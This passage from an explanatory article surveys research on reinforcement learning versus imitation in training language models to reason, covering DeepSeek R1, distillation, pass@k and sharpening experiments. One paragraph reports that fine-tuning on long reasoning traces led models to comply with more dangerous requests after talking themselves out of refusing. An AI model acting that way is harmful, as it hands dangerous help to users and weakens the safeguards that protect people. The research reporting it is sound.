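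Some early attempts with other small models failed. The models' answers became repetitive as they grew longer, and no more accurate. The researchers also tried an AlphaGo-style search over pieces of an answer. But text offers far more possible continuations than a board game, and they couldn't train a value network accurate enough to guide the search. Search could improve individual answers, but they had trouble using it to improve the model repeatedly.

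### Human reasoning and human style

Guo and colleagues avoided human-written reasoning for R1-Zero because they thought it would limit what the model could discover. People's written solutions often leave out the checking and reconsidering that led to them, so a model that copies the solutions has little chance to learn those steps. R1-Zero shows that a model can succeed without human-written reasoning, but not that such reasoning would have limited it.

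Reward alone also left R1-Zero with obvious faults. It was hard to read, mixed English and Chinese in the same answer, and was weak at writing and general questions. The researchers therefore trained R1 in several stages:

1. They collected R1-Zero's correct and readable solutions to thousands of problems. Human annotators rewrote some in a natural, conversational style, and a language model used these as examples for rewriting the rest. The base model then imitated the results.
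2. Reinforcement learning rewarded correct answers and consistent use of one language.
3. The model from stage 2 produced about 600,000 checked solutions. The researchers added 200,000 examples of writing, translation and other tasks, and used the whole collection for supervised fine-tuning.
4. A final round of reinforcement learning combined answer checks with preference models for helpfulness and safety.

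| Test | R1-Zero | R1 after stage 1 | After stage 2 | After stage 3 | Finished R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9% | 59.0% | 74.0% | 78.1% | 79.8% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 75.8% | 66.1% | 70.7% | 71.2% | 71.5% |
| Following precise instructions (IF-Eval) | 46.6% | 71.7% | 72.0% | 78.1% | 83.3% |
| Win rate for chat answers (AlpacaEval 2.0) | 24.7% | 50.1% | 55.8% | 62.1% | 87.6% |

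Stage 1 roughly doubled the win rate for chat answers, which gives some idea of how much R1-Zero's lack of human style had lowered it. Most of the later gain came in stage 4, when training used preference models to reward helpful answers directly.

The human style may have weakened R1's reasoning. R1 scored lower than R1-Zero on GPQA Diamond, and it scored 78.8% on a Chinese mathematics olympiad, compared with 88.1% for R1-Zero. The two models' training differed throughout, so these results don't isolate the effect of style. In a separate test on a smaller model, the reward for keeping to one language slightly reduced programming scores and left mathematics scores about the same.

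The base model scored 15.6% on AIME. In stage 1, imitating a few thousand solutions was enough for about 70% of the improvement that R1-Zero had needed millions of attempts to achieve, though those solutions existed only because R1-Zero had already found them. Guo and colleagues describe the score after stage 1 as a partial loss compared with R1-Zero.

### Copying R1's solutions

For distillation, the researchers fine-tuned smaller Qwen and Llama models on the 800,000 examples from stage 3, without any reinforcement learning. They also trained Qwen2.5-32B, one of the same base models, by reward alone for more than 10,000 steps. The version that copied was better on every test:

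| Test | Reward alone | Copied solutions |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 47.0% | 72.6% |
| MATH-500, a set of competition problems | 91.6% | 94.3% |
| GPQA Diamond | 55.0% | 62.1% |
| LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems | 40.2% | 57.2% |

The comparison favors the copying model, which benefits from what a much larger model had already learned. It still shows that once someone has paid for a strong teacher, imitation can be a cheaper and better way to train a small model than repeating the teacher's reward training. Guo and colleagues estimate that R1-Zero's reward training cost $202,000 and that creating the examples cost $10,000.

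Earlier attempts to imitate ChatGPT had copied its style much better than its abilities. R1's examples were more useful for several reasons. They averaged over 5,000 tokens each and totaled more than 4 billion, compared with at most 150 million in the ChatGPT study. Most were about mathematics and programming, and the researchers had removed wrong solutions. They also contained the working that led to each answer, sometimes including the mistakes and corrections that polished human answers leave out.

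Through distillation, a model can learn by imitation an ability that no human demonstrator had. In the running example, people answer B, the correct answer, 30% of the time. A teacher trained on reward learns to answer B every time, and a student that imitates this teacher perfectly does the same. The student becomes more accurate than the people whose text its base model learned from, even though nothing in its own later training checked whether B was right. A perfect imitator still can't do better than its best demonstrator, which is now a model rather than a person.

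The teacher limits the student most clearly on problems the teacher never solves, because checking its answers leaves no correct solution to copy. When the teacher solves a problem only occasionally, the student can do better than the teacher, because the check removes the failures and the student imitates only the successes. A student can also combine methods from different solutions or average out random mistakes. None of this gives it a reliable way to correct an error that the teacher always makes and the check misses. The distilled 32-billion-parameter model scored below R1 on all four tests in the table.

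Guo and colleagues think going beyond human intelligence may still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning. They also say further training on reward could substantially improve the distilled models, though they left this for others to test.

### Changing the rules after training

R1 and its student models were tested on tasks much like their training tasks. In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when the rules change. SFT stands for supervised fine-tuning and RL for reinforcement learning. The study used Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, which processes both images and text, on two tasks.

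In the first, the model had to combine the numbers on four playing cards to make 24. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. The prompt stated the current rule each time. With a king, an 8, a 4 and a 2, the model could add the cards to make 24 during training. Under the new rule they add up to 27, so the model needs another solution, such as 13 × 2 − 8 ÷ 4.

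In the second task, the model followed directions through city streets. It learned to choose compass directions such as "north" and then had to choose relative ones such as "left". Chu and colleagues also changed what the model saw. They trained it on black cards and tested it on red ones, and trained it in New York and tested it in cities around the world.

All versions began with the same supervised fine-tuning. One then continued with more supervised fine-tuning and another with reinforcement learning, using equal amounts of computation.

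| Change at test time | Starting point | After more fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card values, cards as text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Card values, cards as images | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Type of direction, streets as text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Type of direction, streets as images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |
| Card color | 23.6% | 13.7% | 41.2% |
| City | 16.7% | 11.1% | 77.8% |

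The figures for the changed type of direction show the share of correct steps, and the others show success rates. Fine-tuning lowered performance in every row and reinforcement learning raised it, though 15% is still a poor score at the card game.

Both kinds of training used only one rule, so neither required the model to use the rule in the prompt. A likely explanation for the difference is that reinforcement learning adjusts answers the model already gives, which leaves more of its ability to follow instructions intact. More fine-tuning on demonstrations that all follow the old rule can override that ability. A model that still writes "north" when it has to choose between left and right will get almost every step wrong, even if it has identified the right direction.

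The method also gave the model feedback and let it revise its answer several times, and much of the advantage depended on this practice. Reinforcement learning improved performance on the text card game under the new rule by 5.99 percentage points with ten rounds of checking, but by only 0.48 points with one round.

Demonstrations were still necessary. When Chu and colleagues applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model in the card game, it wrote long, rambling responses. The program couldn't extract an answer to reward, and every run failed. Reinforcement learning also failed to repair a model that kept applying the old rule after too much fine-tuning.

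### Longer training on better solutions

In April 2026, Ren, Wang and colleagues argued in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* that earlier studies had often stopped fine-tuning too soon or used poor data. They fine-tuned Qwen3-14B-Base on 20,480 mathematics problems with long, correct solutions written by a larger Qwen model. After one pass through the data, mathematics scores had risen, but some scores in other subjects had barely improved or had fallen. After eight passes, most of those scores had recovered and exceeded the base model's.

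During the dip, the model wrote very long answers and kept returning to unproductive approaches. Its answers became shorter as its scores recovered. It seems to have learned to imitate the form of long reasoning before it learned to solve problems with it. With the same batch size and number of training steps, repeating a small set of examples helped more than going through a larger set once. Eight passes through 2,500 examples led to a score of 61.7% on AIME, compared with 48.0% after one pass through 20,000.

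To test the effect of the solutions themselves, Ren and colleagues trained the same base model on different datasets:

| Training data | AIME 2024 | Graduate-level science | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 14.7% | 44.1% | 37.5% |
| Long model-written solutions | 66.0% | 63.3% | 55.1% |
| The same solutions without the long reasoning | 17.0% | 48.3% | 40.3% |
| Human-written solutions | 14.0% | 38.4% | 20.4% |
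| Long solutions to a number game | 41.7% | 53.0% | 43.8% |

Training on the human-written solutions made the model worse on all three tests. This somewhat supports DeepSeek's doubts about human demonstrations, but these solutions were often short and sometimes skipped steps. A fairer test would have people write out their false starts and checks.

The number game was Countdown, in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, much as in Chu and colleagues' card game. Its solutions contain no science or programming, so the model must have learned something more general, such as how to check a result or return to an earlier step. Results also depended on the base model. After training on the long mathematics solutions, the 14-billion-parameter model improved broadly, while one with 1.7 billion parameters improved little or got worse.

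Training on the long solutions also transferred some harmful behavior. Models complied with more dangerous requests, often after reasoning that they didn't need to refuse, for instance because the information was for education. A rule-based detector found this kind of self-justification in 67.3% of responses, compared with 31.0% after training without the long reasoning and 6.3% before training.

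Ren and colleagues also compared fine-tuning with GRPO, using the same base model, problems and number of updates. Fine-tuning did better on all five reasoning tests, but the methods used different amounts of computation, and GRPO is sensitive to its settings. The researchers don't conclude that fine-tuning is better in general.

### More solutions to each problem

Another problem with earlier comparisons is that the two methods are often given different amounts of data. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, pointed out that reinforcement learning may use eight attempts at each problem where fine-tuning uses one correct solution. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems and tested it on twelve general reasoning tasks. Reinforcement learning raised the average score on these tasks from 33.8 to 43.8. Fine-tuning on one solution per problem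 improved mathematics scores about as much as reinforcement learning did, but it did worse on the general tasks.

Increasing the fine-tuning data to about 39,000 solutions, the number of correct ones that reinforcement learning had produced, almost closed the gap. Adding 98,000 wrong solutions, to match the total number of attempts, made the two methods about equal. Copying wrong solutions may help because many of their steps are still correct.

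With one solution per problem, fine-tuning on the reinforcement-trained model's solutions led to better general reasoning than fine-tuning on those of Qwen3-14B, a stronger model. Mixing the two sources worked better still. In the largest dataset, where 90% of the solutions came from the reinforcement-trained model and 10% from Qwen3-14B, fine-tuning beat reinforcement learning on the general tasks.

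Hou and colleagues suggest that larger datasets help by including rare methods. Using a language model, they identified 138 methods in the solutions. Models trained on more solutions per problem used the rare methods more often in other subjects and solved more questions with them. This is consistent with their explanation but doesn't establish it, because the larger datasets also contained more of everything else.

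Some of the measured gap may come from how the model formats its answers rather than how well it reasons. After copying one Qwen3-14B solution per problem, the model scored 1.1% on MMLU-Pro, a ten-option multiple-choice test where guessing would score about 10%. A score that low probably means the scoring program often failed to find an answer. Reinforcement learning raised the score to 45.7%, and part of that increase could come from stating answers more clearly.

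### How much of the slogan survives

Reinforcement learning and fine-tuning can produce different results even when both use the same problems. In *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) trained two base models with each method on identical datasets. On a test of everyday knowledge, Qwen2.5-7B's score fell from 77.6% to 30.1% after fine-tuning, but only to 76.1% after reinforcement learning. Here, reinforcement learning mainly preserved an ability the model already had rather than transferring a new one. On a science test, however, it raised the smaller Qwen3-4B's score from 78.5% to 89.5%, while fine-tuning lowered it to 51.8%.

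Shi and colleagues also compared the models' internal activations. Fine-tuning quickly added many specialised features, or patterns of activation, whereas reinforcement learning changed the base model's features more gradually. Suppressing a small set of features made the reinforcement-trained models worse at several tasks, and strengthening the same features made the base models better. This is evidence that those features contribute to the transfer, though fine-tuning might be able to strengthen them too.

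"SFT memorizes, RL generalizes" is therefore a fair warning about fine-tuning on a small set of similar demonstrations, but it doesn't hold for the two objectives in general. Fine-tuning can generalise when the base model is strong, the solutions are varied and complete, and training lasts long enough. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) tries to narrow the gap for models that read images by filtering the fine-tuning data. The re-tests don't make reinforcement learning unnecessary, because in Hou and colleagues' best result, nine-tenths of the solutions came from a model that had already trained on reward.

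### On-policy distillation

Several methods combine demonstrations and reward in the same stage of training. One gives the model the beginning of a correct solution to a problem it never solves, and rewards it for finishing the rest. This makes the model more likely to produce at least one right answer for GRPO to reinforce. Jiang and colleagues describe a version that uses the imitative loss on the supplied beginning and a reinforcement-learning loss on the model's continuation. Another method switches to demonstrations when the model does badly on a problem and returns to reward when it improves.

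On-policy distillation combines the two kinds of signal more closely. The student writes an answer, and the teacher scores every token by how likely it would have been to write that token at that point:

score = log p_teacher(token | text so far) − log p_student(token | text so far)

Suppose the student gives answers A, B and C probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, while the teacher gives them 5%, 90% and 5%. Answer A scores log(0.05/0.5), or −2.30, B scores +1.10 and C scores −1.39. Training on these scores makes B more likely and the others less likely. The student's average score is −1.10, which is minus its KL divergence from the teacher. The average reaches its maximum of 0 only when the student's probabilities match the teacher's.

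The method is non-imitative in form, but it trains the student to imitate the teacher, so the teacher is both demonstrator and judge. Like DAgger, it gives the student feedback on its own mistakes, whereas ordinary distillation shows the student only text the teacher wrote.

The scores are also more detailed than an answer check, since a solution of 5,000 tokens gets 5,000 scores instead of one. If all eight answers to a problem are wrong, GRPO has nothing to reinforce, but a teacher can still score each step and favor the better ones. The student doesn't have to find a complete correct solution by luck, although it does have to sample a good next step often enough for training to reinforce it.

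This method requires the teacher's probabilities, which a company may not provide even if it sells access to the model's answers. The scores may also be unreliable when the student writes something very unlike the teacher's own text. And if the teacher wrongly prefers A, the student learns to prefer A too. Developers can reduce this problem by adding a reward for correct answers, so a right answer can get a high total score even when the teacher gives it a low probability.

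## Whether reward adds abilities or selects existing ones

R1-Zero's accuracy on a mathematics contest rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, but the increase doesn't show whether the model learned new methods or became more reliable with old ones. Researchers try to distinguish these possibilities with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct.

Suppose one model has a 10% chance of solving each problem in a test on any attempt. Its pass@1 is 10%. The chance that it fails a problem 64 times in a row is 0.9⁶⁴, or about 0.1%, so its pass@64 is about 99.9%. Another model always solves the same 60% of the problems and never solves the rest, so it scores 60% on both measures. The second model is better for a user who wants one answer, but the first solves more problems when it can make many attempts and a judge can pick out the correct answers.

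If reward training adds abilities, pass@k should rise even when k is large. If it only makes existing solutions more likely, pass@1 should rise but pass@k at large k should not.

To reduce the noise in the estimate, researchers usually draw n answers to each problem, with n at least as large as k, and count the correct ones, c. They then calculate

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. This is the chance that a random k of the n answers include a correct one. If 2 of 256 answers are correct, pass@64 is 44%.

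### Base models with many attempts

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after training on verifiable rewards. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but their starting models usually did better when both were given tens or hundreds of attempts. The pattern was similar in mathematics, programming and problems with images. On one set of science and mathematics questions, a 32-billion-parameter base model scored about 9 points higher than its trained version with 128 attempts each.

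They also followed Qwen2.5-7B while GRPO trained it on 2,000 competition problems:

| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Pass@256 fell even on the training problems. A likely reason is that training favors the methods that succeed most often, so the model stops using rarer methods that solve a few other problems. Sampling the trained model at a higher temperature, to make its answers as varied as the base model's, recovered only part of the loss.

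The loss did not appear in every result. Yue and colleagues tried six reinforcement learning algorithms, and in the main comparison the models trained with each of them had a slightly higher pass@256 on MATH-500 than the base model. The improvement at k = 1 was much larger and more consistent than any change at k = 256.

On AIME 2024, a 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once in 1,024 attempts. Its trained version solved 19, all among those 23. Yue and colleagues also found that the base model gave high probability to the trained model's answers, but they checked this on only two problems.

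By contrast, a small Qwen model distilled from R1's solutions solved more problems than its base model at every k. Imitating a stronger model therefore added solutions that the base model hardly ever produced, while reward mostly made the model use its existing solutions more often.

### Lucky guesses and the choice of k

Pass@k counts a right answer even if the reasoning is wrong. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would have a 64% chance of producing the right one within 1,024 tries.

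Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems, with success rates below 5%. On the school mathematics test GSM8K, the base model answered 25 such problems correctly, and for 24 of them at least one solution was sound. On AIME, it had a sound solution to five of the six problems they could judge. These are small samples, but the base models also caught up in programming, where passing every test by luck is much harder.

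The choice of k is a more serious difficulty. With enough attempts, even random typing would eventually produce a correct solution. Yue and colleagues used at most 1,024 attempts because running that many is still practical. If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, its pass@64 on that problem is 6% and its pass@1024 is 64%, so whether it "already has" the ability depends on which number the researcher reports.

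A model that is right once in 1,000 attempts is of little use to a person who can't check its answers. Raising that rate to 99% would make the model useful to that person. But pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if any of k attempts is correct, would show almost no improvement if k were large enough.

### Sharpening without reward

If reward training only concentrates probability on answers the base model already prefers, a different way of sampling might achieve the same. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tested this by drawing whole answers from a sharpened distribution:

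q(x) = p(x)⁴ / Z

where p is the base model's distribution and Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. They call this power sampling.

Low temperature, by contrast, adjusts probabilities one token at a time. In the earlier chess example, the queen move has a probability of 40% and the two knight moves have 30% each. The knight moves share a first character, so their combined probability is 60% at that step. A temperature of 0.25 raises these probabilities to the fourth power, and with 0.4⁴ against 0.6⁴, the queen move is chosen only 16% of the time. Power sampling raises the probability of each whole move to the fourth power, and with 0.4⁴ against 0.3⁴ for each knight move, the queen move is chosen 61% of the time. Power sampling can therefore favor an unlikely first step that leads to one very likely solution.

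Nobody can calculate Z, because it is a sum over all possible texts. Karan and Du's program instead drafts part of an answer, picks a random point in it and rewrites everything after that point. It keeps the new version with probability

min(1, [p(new)⁴ · s(old | new)] / [p(old)⁴ · s(new | old)])

where s(new | old) is the chance of proposing the new version from the old one. Z cancels out of the ratio. The program makes ten such attempts before extending the draft by another 192 tokens.

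| Model and test | Ordinary sampling | Low temperature | Power sampling | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, mathematics | 49.6% | 69.0% | 74.8% | 78.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, programming | 32.9% | 51.2% | 57.3% | 53.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 49.8% | 62.8% | 70.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, programming | 32.9% | 52.4% | 62.2% | 56.1% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, mathematics | 40.0% | 47.8% | 50.8% | 40.6% |
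| Phi-3.5-mini, programming | 21.3% | 58.5% | 73.2% | 13.4% |

In the first row, power sampling achieved 87% of GRPO's gain, and low temperature alone achieved two-thirds. Power sampling also kept the base model's high pass@k, but it has to generate about nine times as many tokens.

The reward-trained models were fairly weak baselines. They had trained only on mathematics, and Phi's programming score fell after training. Their gains were also much smaller than R1-Zero's, so the comparison shows that sharpening can account for much of what modest reward training does, but it provides little evidence about longer training.

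Sharpening, like a majority vote, doesn't check whether an answer is right. Power sampling works on these tests because the models' likelier answers tend to be better.

### Success after none in 128 attempts

Other experiments, including ProRL (2025), found gains that remained at large k. ProRL trained a model on rewards for much longer than usual. *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) reports that ProRL's clearest gains were on letter puzzles that the base model did badly on.

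Sun and colleagues looked for a clearer case with puzzles based on Manufactoria, a 2010 browser game in which factories sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. They invented a programming language for the puzzles, so the solutions couldn't have appeared in pre-training text. In one family of puzzles, the program has to accept any tape that contains a certain sequence of colours. Qwen3-4B made 128 attempts at each of 100 test puzzles and solved none. If its average success rate had been above about 1 in 4,000, it would very probably have succeeded at least once.

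Training that rewarded only complete solutions made no progress. The researchers then gave partial credit for each test a program passed. After this warm-up, they went back to rewarding only complete solutions. For about 450 more steps, fewer than 1% of programs were fully correct. The success rate then suddenly climbed to nearly 100%.

Partial credit seems to have been essential because it made complete solutions just common enough to reinforce. Each step sampled 768 programs, so even a success rate of 0.5% would have supplied about four correct ones. But in the earlier experiment by Clay and colleagues, partial credit never led to a right answer when the starting success rate was 0%. The difference may depend on whether partly correct answers lead towards complete ones.

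In tests with another kind of program, the new skills carried over to harder problems and to some combinations of familiar ones. They rarely helped with problems that needed a different approach.

### Combining known skills

In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked whether reward can teach a model to combine skills it already has. They taught a model several functions that transform strings, for example by reversing or repeating them, and gave the functions meaningless names such as "func_16". They then hid the definitions and rewarded the model for predicting the functions' outputs.

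Rewarding the model for single functions didn't teach it to apply one function to the output of another. When training included nested pairs, the model also learned to handle deeper nesting than it had trained on. Fine-tuning on its own correct answers did not have this effect. The skill also transferred to the number game Countdown if the model had already learned the game's basic operations.

*From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2025), a blog summary with the same title as the paper, reports the pass@k results. The base model caught up with the trained model on single functions as k grew, as Yue and colleagues had found, but the trained model stayed well ahead on three or more nested functions. Yuan and colleagues argue that earlier studies found no new skills because they used tasks the base models could already solve with enough attempts.

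*OMEGA* (2025) reports an apparently conflicting result. It rewarded models for separate mathematical skills, then tested them on problems that required two skills together. The models became good at each skill but usually failed to combine them, which fits Yuan and colleagues' finding that rewarding single functions isn't enough. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) likewise recommends training on combined tasks, which also improved the separate skills. *OMEGA* also found almost no improvement on problems that required a new strategy.

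### Building shortcuts

Researchers can't inspect all of a large model's pre-training data. For *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) therefore trained a small model from scratch on an invented system for rewriting strings. One rule might replace "ae" with "c", and another "bc" with "a". The model first learned to apply single rules, and was then rewarded for reducing a long string to a given symbol.

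Answers could be at most 256 tokens long, too short to solve the harder problems one rule at a time. On the two hardest levels, the pre-trained model solved none of 32 problems, even with 1,024 attempts per problem. After reward training, the model could solve problems at these levels within 16 attempts. It had learned to merge steps, for example by replacing "bae" directly with "a". The researchers could tell valid shortcuts from lucky mistakes by checking every step against the rules.

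Fine-tuning on the model's own successes improved it faster at first but then levelled off. A successful answer may contain an invalid step, and fine-tuning copies the whole answer. GRPO also learns from failures. If n of G answers succeed, and a certain step appears in k⁺ of the successes and k⁻ of the failures, the push towards that step is proportional to

k⁺ / n − k⁻ / (G − n)

Suppose 4 of 16 answers succeed, and an invalid step appears in one of the successes and nine of the failures. GRPO makes the step less likely because it appears in 25% of the successes and 75% of the failures, while fine-tuning on the successes would train the model to copy it.

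Reward training produced these shortcuts reliably only when the pre-training examples often applied several reductions in a row, which gave the model sequences of steps it could later compress. The same number of reductions scattered among other steps was not enough.

The researchers repeated the experiment with Qwen3-4B and logic circuits. With 16 attempts at each problem, the reward-trained model solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of the 40 problems at each of four difficulty levels, while its starting model rarely solved any even with 1,024 attempts. The length limit again made these problems hard, so the starting model might have solved many of them with a higher limit. Training with reward taught the model shorter procedures, which is a smaller achievement than teaching it to solve problems that the starting model couldn't solve at any length.

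In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) saw no new methods emerge from reward training. They first fine-tuned versions of a small Qwen model on arithmetic puzzles whose solutions worked forwards from the start, backwards from the result, or used a mixture of both. Reward training on harder puzzles then brought the forward-only model to about 60% accuracy and the backward-only model to about 50%. The model trained on both methods reached at least 95%, mostly by learning which method suited each puzzle.

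These findings are compatible with those of Abdulsalam and colleagues. Krishnamurthy and colleagues trained on reward for at most 1,000 steps, whereas the merged steps in the string experiment became common only after about 5,000 training steps. Their puzzles also never required the model to find a shortcut.

### A curriculum with a teacher

In June 2026, Cai, Fang and colleagues, in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, reported gains at large k on ordinary mathematics tests. They first identified the problems that a model solved only after many attempts or failed to solve in 256. They trained the model to imitate a teacher's worked solutions to 20 of these, then trained it with GRPO on problems of suitable difficulty. They repeated this three times with each of five models.

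The curriculum raised average pass@256 by 9.8 points, while ordinary reward training lowered it by 0.5. Counting each model separately, the base models had failed to solve 538 problems in 256 attempts each. After the curriculum, the models solved 226 of these but failed 38 that the base models had solved.

The study doesn't show that reward alone can do this, because the teacher's solutions are demonstrations. The main comparison didn't include a version trained on those solutions without the later reward. Some starting scores are also suspiciously low. One of the five models, an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from R1, scored 0% on AIME 2024 and 15.2% on MATH-500 with one attempt, far below the larger distilled model in DeepSeek's own tests. If a length limit cut off many answers, some of the gain may come from learning to finish sooner.

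### Chess models from pre-training to reward

Shen and colleagues studied how the two kinds of training interact in chess, where they could control the data and check every move. They pre-trained models of ten sizes, from 5 million to 1 billion parameters, on human games from Lichess. The models learned to predict each move as four tokens giving the piece, its starting square, its destination and any special feature such as check.

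Fine-tuning then taught the models to consider several lines of play before answering. To make the examples, the researchers sampled continuations from a pre-trained model and arranged them as a tree, so that lines with the same first moves shared a branch. Each example listed these lines as the reasoning and ended with the correct solution. The models reasoned entirely in chess moves.

Finally, GRPO trained the models on puzzles from a set of 156,000. The reward was 1 if the model found every move of the solution and 0 otherwise. The test used 1,480 other puzzles.

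The researchers ran this last stage from 36 pre-trained checkpoints, covering four model sizes and different amounts of pre-training. They summarised the results as

accuracy = f(L) + g(N, T) · (log₁₀ C − log₁₀ C₀)

Accuracy means pass@1, L is the loss on unseen human games after pre-training, N is the number of parameters, and T is the number of pre-training tokens. C is the computation used for reward training, and C₀ is a fixed reference amount. The first term is the accuracy at C₀, and g is the gain in accuracy from each tenfold increase in C, so a g of 0.05 means a gain of 5 percentage points.

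Pre-training loss strongly predicted accuracy after reward training, with a rank correlation of −0.93 at the smallest amount of reward computation and −0.99 at the largest. Models that had trained on more human games also improved faster during reward training, while model size had a weaker effect on the rate. The formula covers only the range in which accuracy is still rising steadily, so it doesn't predict where improvement would stop.

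The best split of computation between pre-training and reward training depended on the total compute budget. When the budget was small, longer pre-training was better, because reward training couldn't make up for a weak start. As the budget grew, extra pre-training helped less, and the best share for reward training rose from 5% to 32% for the 20-million-parameter model. The fitted formula gave a best share of about 20% for a 50-million-parameter model and 28% for a 680-million-parameter model, each at the budget where that size first became the best choice.

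These shares apply to pass@1. Reward training hardly changed pass@16 in the larger models and sometimes lowered it slightly, whereas more pre-training often raised it. This agrees with the findings of Yue and colleagues.

#### Which moves became more likely

Shen and colleagues then compared the probability of every legal move before and after reward training. On easy puzzles, the correct move was usually already among the model's top three, and training strengthened it. On harder puzzles, training more often lifted a correct move from below 5% into the top three, but it also more often strengthened a wrong move that the model already preferred.

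If reward only sharpened the model, each new probability would be proportional to a power of the old one, as in power sampling. A single exponent fitted the data only moderately well, and the best exponent varied considerably between positions.

If a model makes a move with a probability of 4%, 16 samples will include that move 48% of the time. But if a puzzle needs three such moves in a row, and their probabilities are independent, the model solves it only about once in 15,600 attempts. Raising the probability of each move to 60% lets the model solve the puzzle 22% of the time. Selection among individual steps can therefore let the model find whole solutions it would almost never have produced before. This helps explain why experiments on long combinations of steps find new abilities more often than experiments on problems the base model sometimes solves.

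After reward training, the models considered more and better candidate moves, but they didn't look further ahead. They still struggled to find lines longer than five moves.

#### The mathematics check

To test the pattern outside chess, Shen and colleagues pre-trained a one-billion-parameter language model on mostly mathematical text. They took 14 checkpoints between 10 billion and 200 billion tokens, fine-tuned each on worked solutions, and then trained it on reward. Lower pre-training loss again predicted higher accuracy after reward training, and checkpoints with more pre-training improved faster. All the checkpoints came from one pre-training run, so the results support the link with pre-training loss but don't show the effect of model size.

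### Coverage as a condition for reward

The chess results fit the idea that reward training depends on coverage, the probability a model already gives to good answers. Tsilivis et al. (2026), in *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, prove a version of this for simple models learning whether a string of d bits contains an odd number of ones. The training data mix short answers with long demonstrations that work through the problem. Next-token prediction followed by reward training learns the task efficiently as long as the share of long demonstrations isn't exponentially small in d. For 50 bits, one long demonstration in 50 examples is enough, but one in 2⁵⁰ is too few. The proof also shows that answers get longer during reward training because the long method is the one that succeeds.

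When coverage is too low, demonstrations can supply what is missing. Karan, Chen and Du (2026), in *Finetuning with Sampling*, start with an expert's solution and repeatedly revise it into text the base model finds more likely, while a check ensures that it remains correct. The distribution they aim for is

p(x) / Z if x is a correct solution of the same kind, and 0 otherwise

A model that often succeeded could produce such solutions by sampling attempts and discarding the failures. Starting from the expert's solution removes the need to find a success by chance. Karan and colleagues report that ordinary fine-tuning on the revised solutions rivals reinforcement learning, often with less loss of earlier abilities, and can teach more than sharpening would.

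### How much each signal contributes

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, compared how much information pre-training and answer checks provide. Choosing one token from a vocabulary of 65,536 takes 16 bits, so pre-training can supply up to about 16 bits per token. An answer check supplies at most one bit for a whole answer. For an answer of 5,000 tokens, the limit is about 80,000 bits from pre-training and one bit from an answer check.

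Both signals usually provide less. A token that the model already expected with 50% probability carries one bit. If a model succeeds with probability p, the check provides on average

−p · log₂ p − (1 − p) · log₂(1 − p)

bits, which is 1 when p is 50%, 0.47 when it is 10% and 0.08 when it is 1%. By this count, R1-Zero's 5.3 million answers brought at most 5.3 million bits about whether they were correct, or roughly 660 kilobytes.

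The usual reply is that those few bits matter more, because every bit from an answer check concerns whether the model succeeded, while much of the information in web text is about names and wording. A little information can also have a large effect on a model that has already learned a lot, as Vergara-Browne and colleagues found with programs of a few hundred bytes.

Counting bits also leaves out computation. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in three days and got one bit from the result of each, yet it became much stronger than any person. It also used the rules of Go in its simulations, but those rules are short, so most of its skill came from working out their consequences.

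Byrnes argued in a 2026 post, *LLMs are (still) mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL*, that imitation is still the main source of language models' abilities. One commenter doubted that it means much to say what share of those abilities comes from imitation. The commenter was confident only that models get most of their basic concepts, along with many correlated traits, from pre-training, and that reinforcement learning then shapes both to varying degrees.

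The commenters also disagreed about what the share implies for safety. If a model's goals come mainly from human text, they may stay fairly close to human ones. A critic replied that nobody can say how quickly more reward training would reduce a model's friendliness. Another commenter agreed that theory sets no limit on this, but thought experience with existing models now provides some evidence.

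People often compare the stages of training to a cake. In the version from the RLHF Book's *Lecture 5*, pre-training is the bulk of the cake, instruction tuning is the icing and reinforcement learning is the cherry. The lecture adds that reinforcement learning for agents may now take a larger share of the computation than the cherry suggests.

Shares of ability are harder to measure than shares of computation, because there is no unique way to divide the credit when one kind of training depends on the other. In the running example, pre-training alone gives 30% accuracy, and adding reward raises it to 100%. Without pre-training, the model would almost never produce an answer that could be rewarded, so its accuracy would be about 0%. Removing reward therefore lowers accuracy by 70 points, and removing pre-training lowers it by about 100. The two drops add up to about 170 points, more than the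 100 points there are to divide.

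## Mathematics judged by a proof checker

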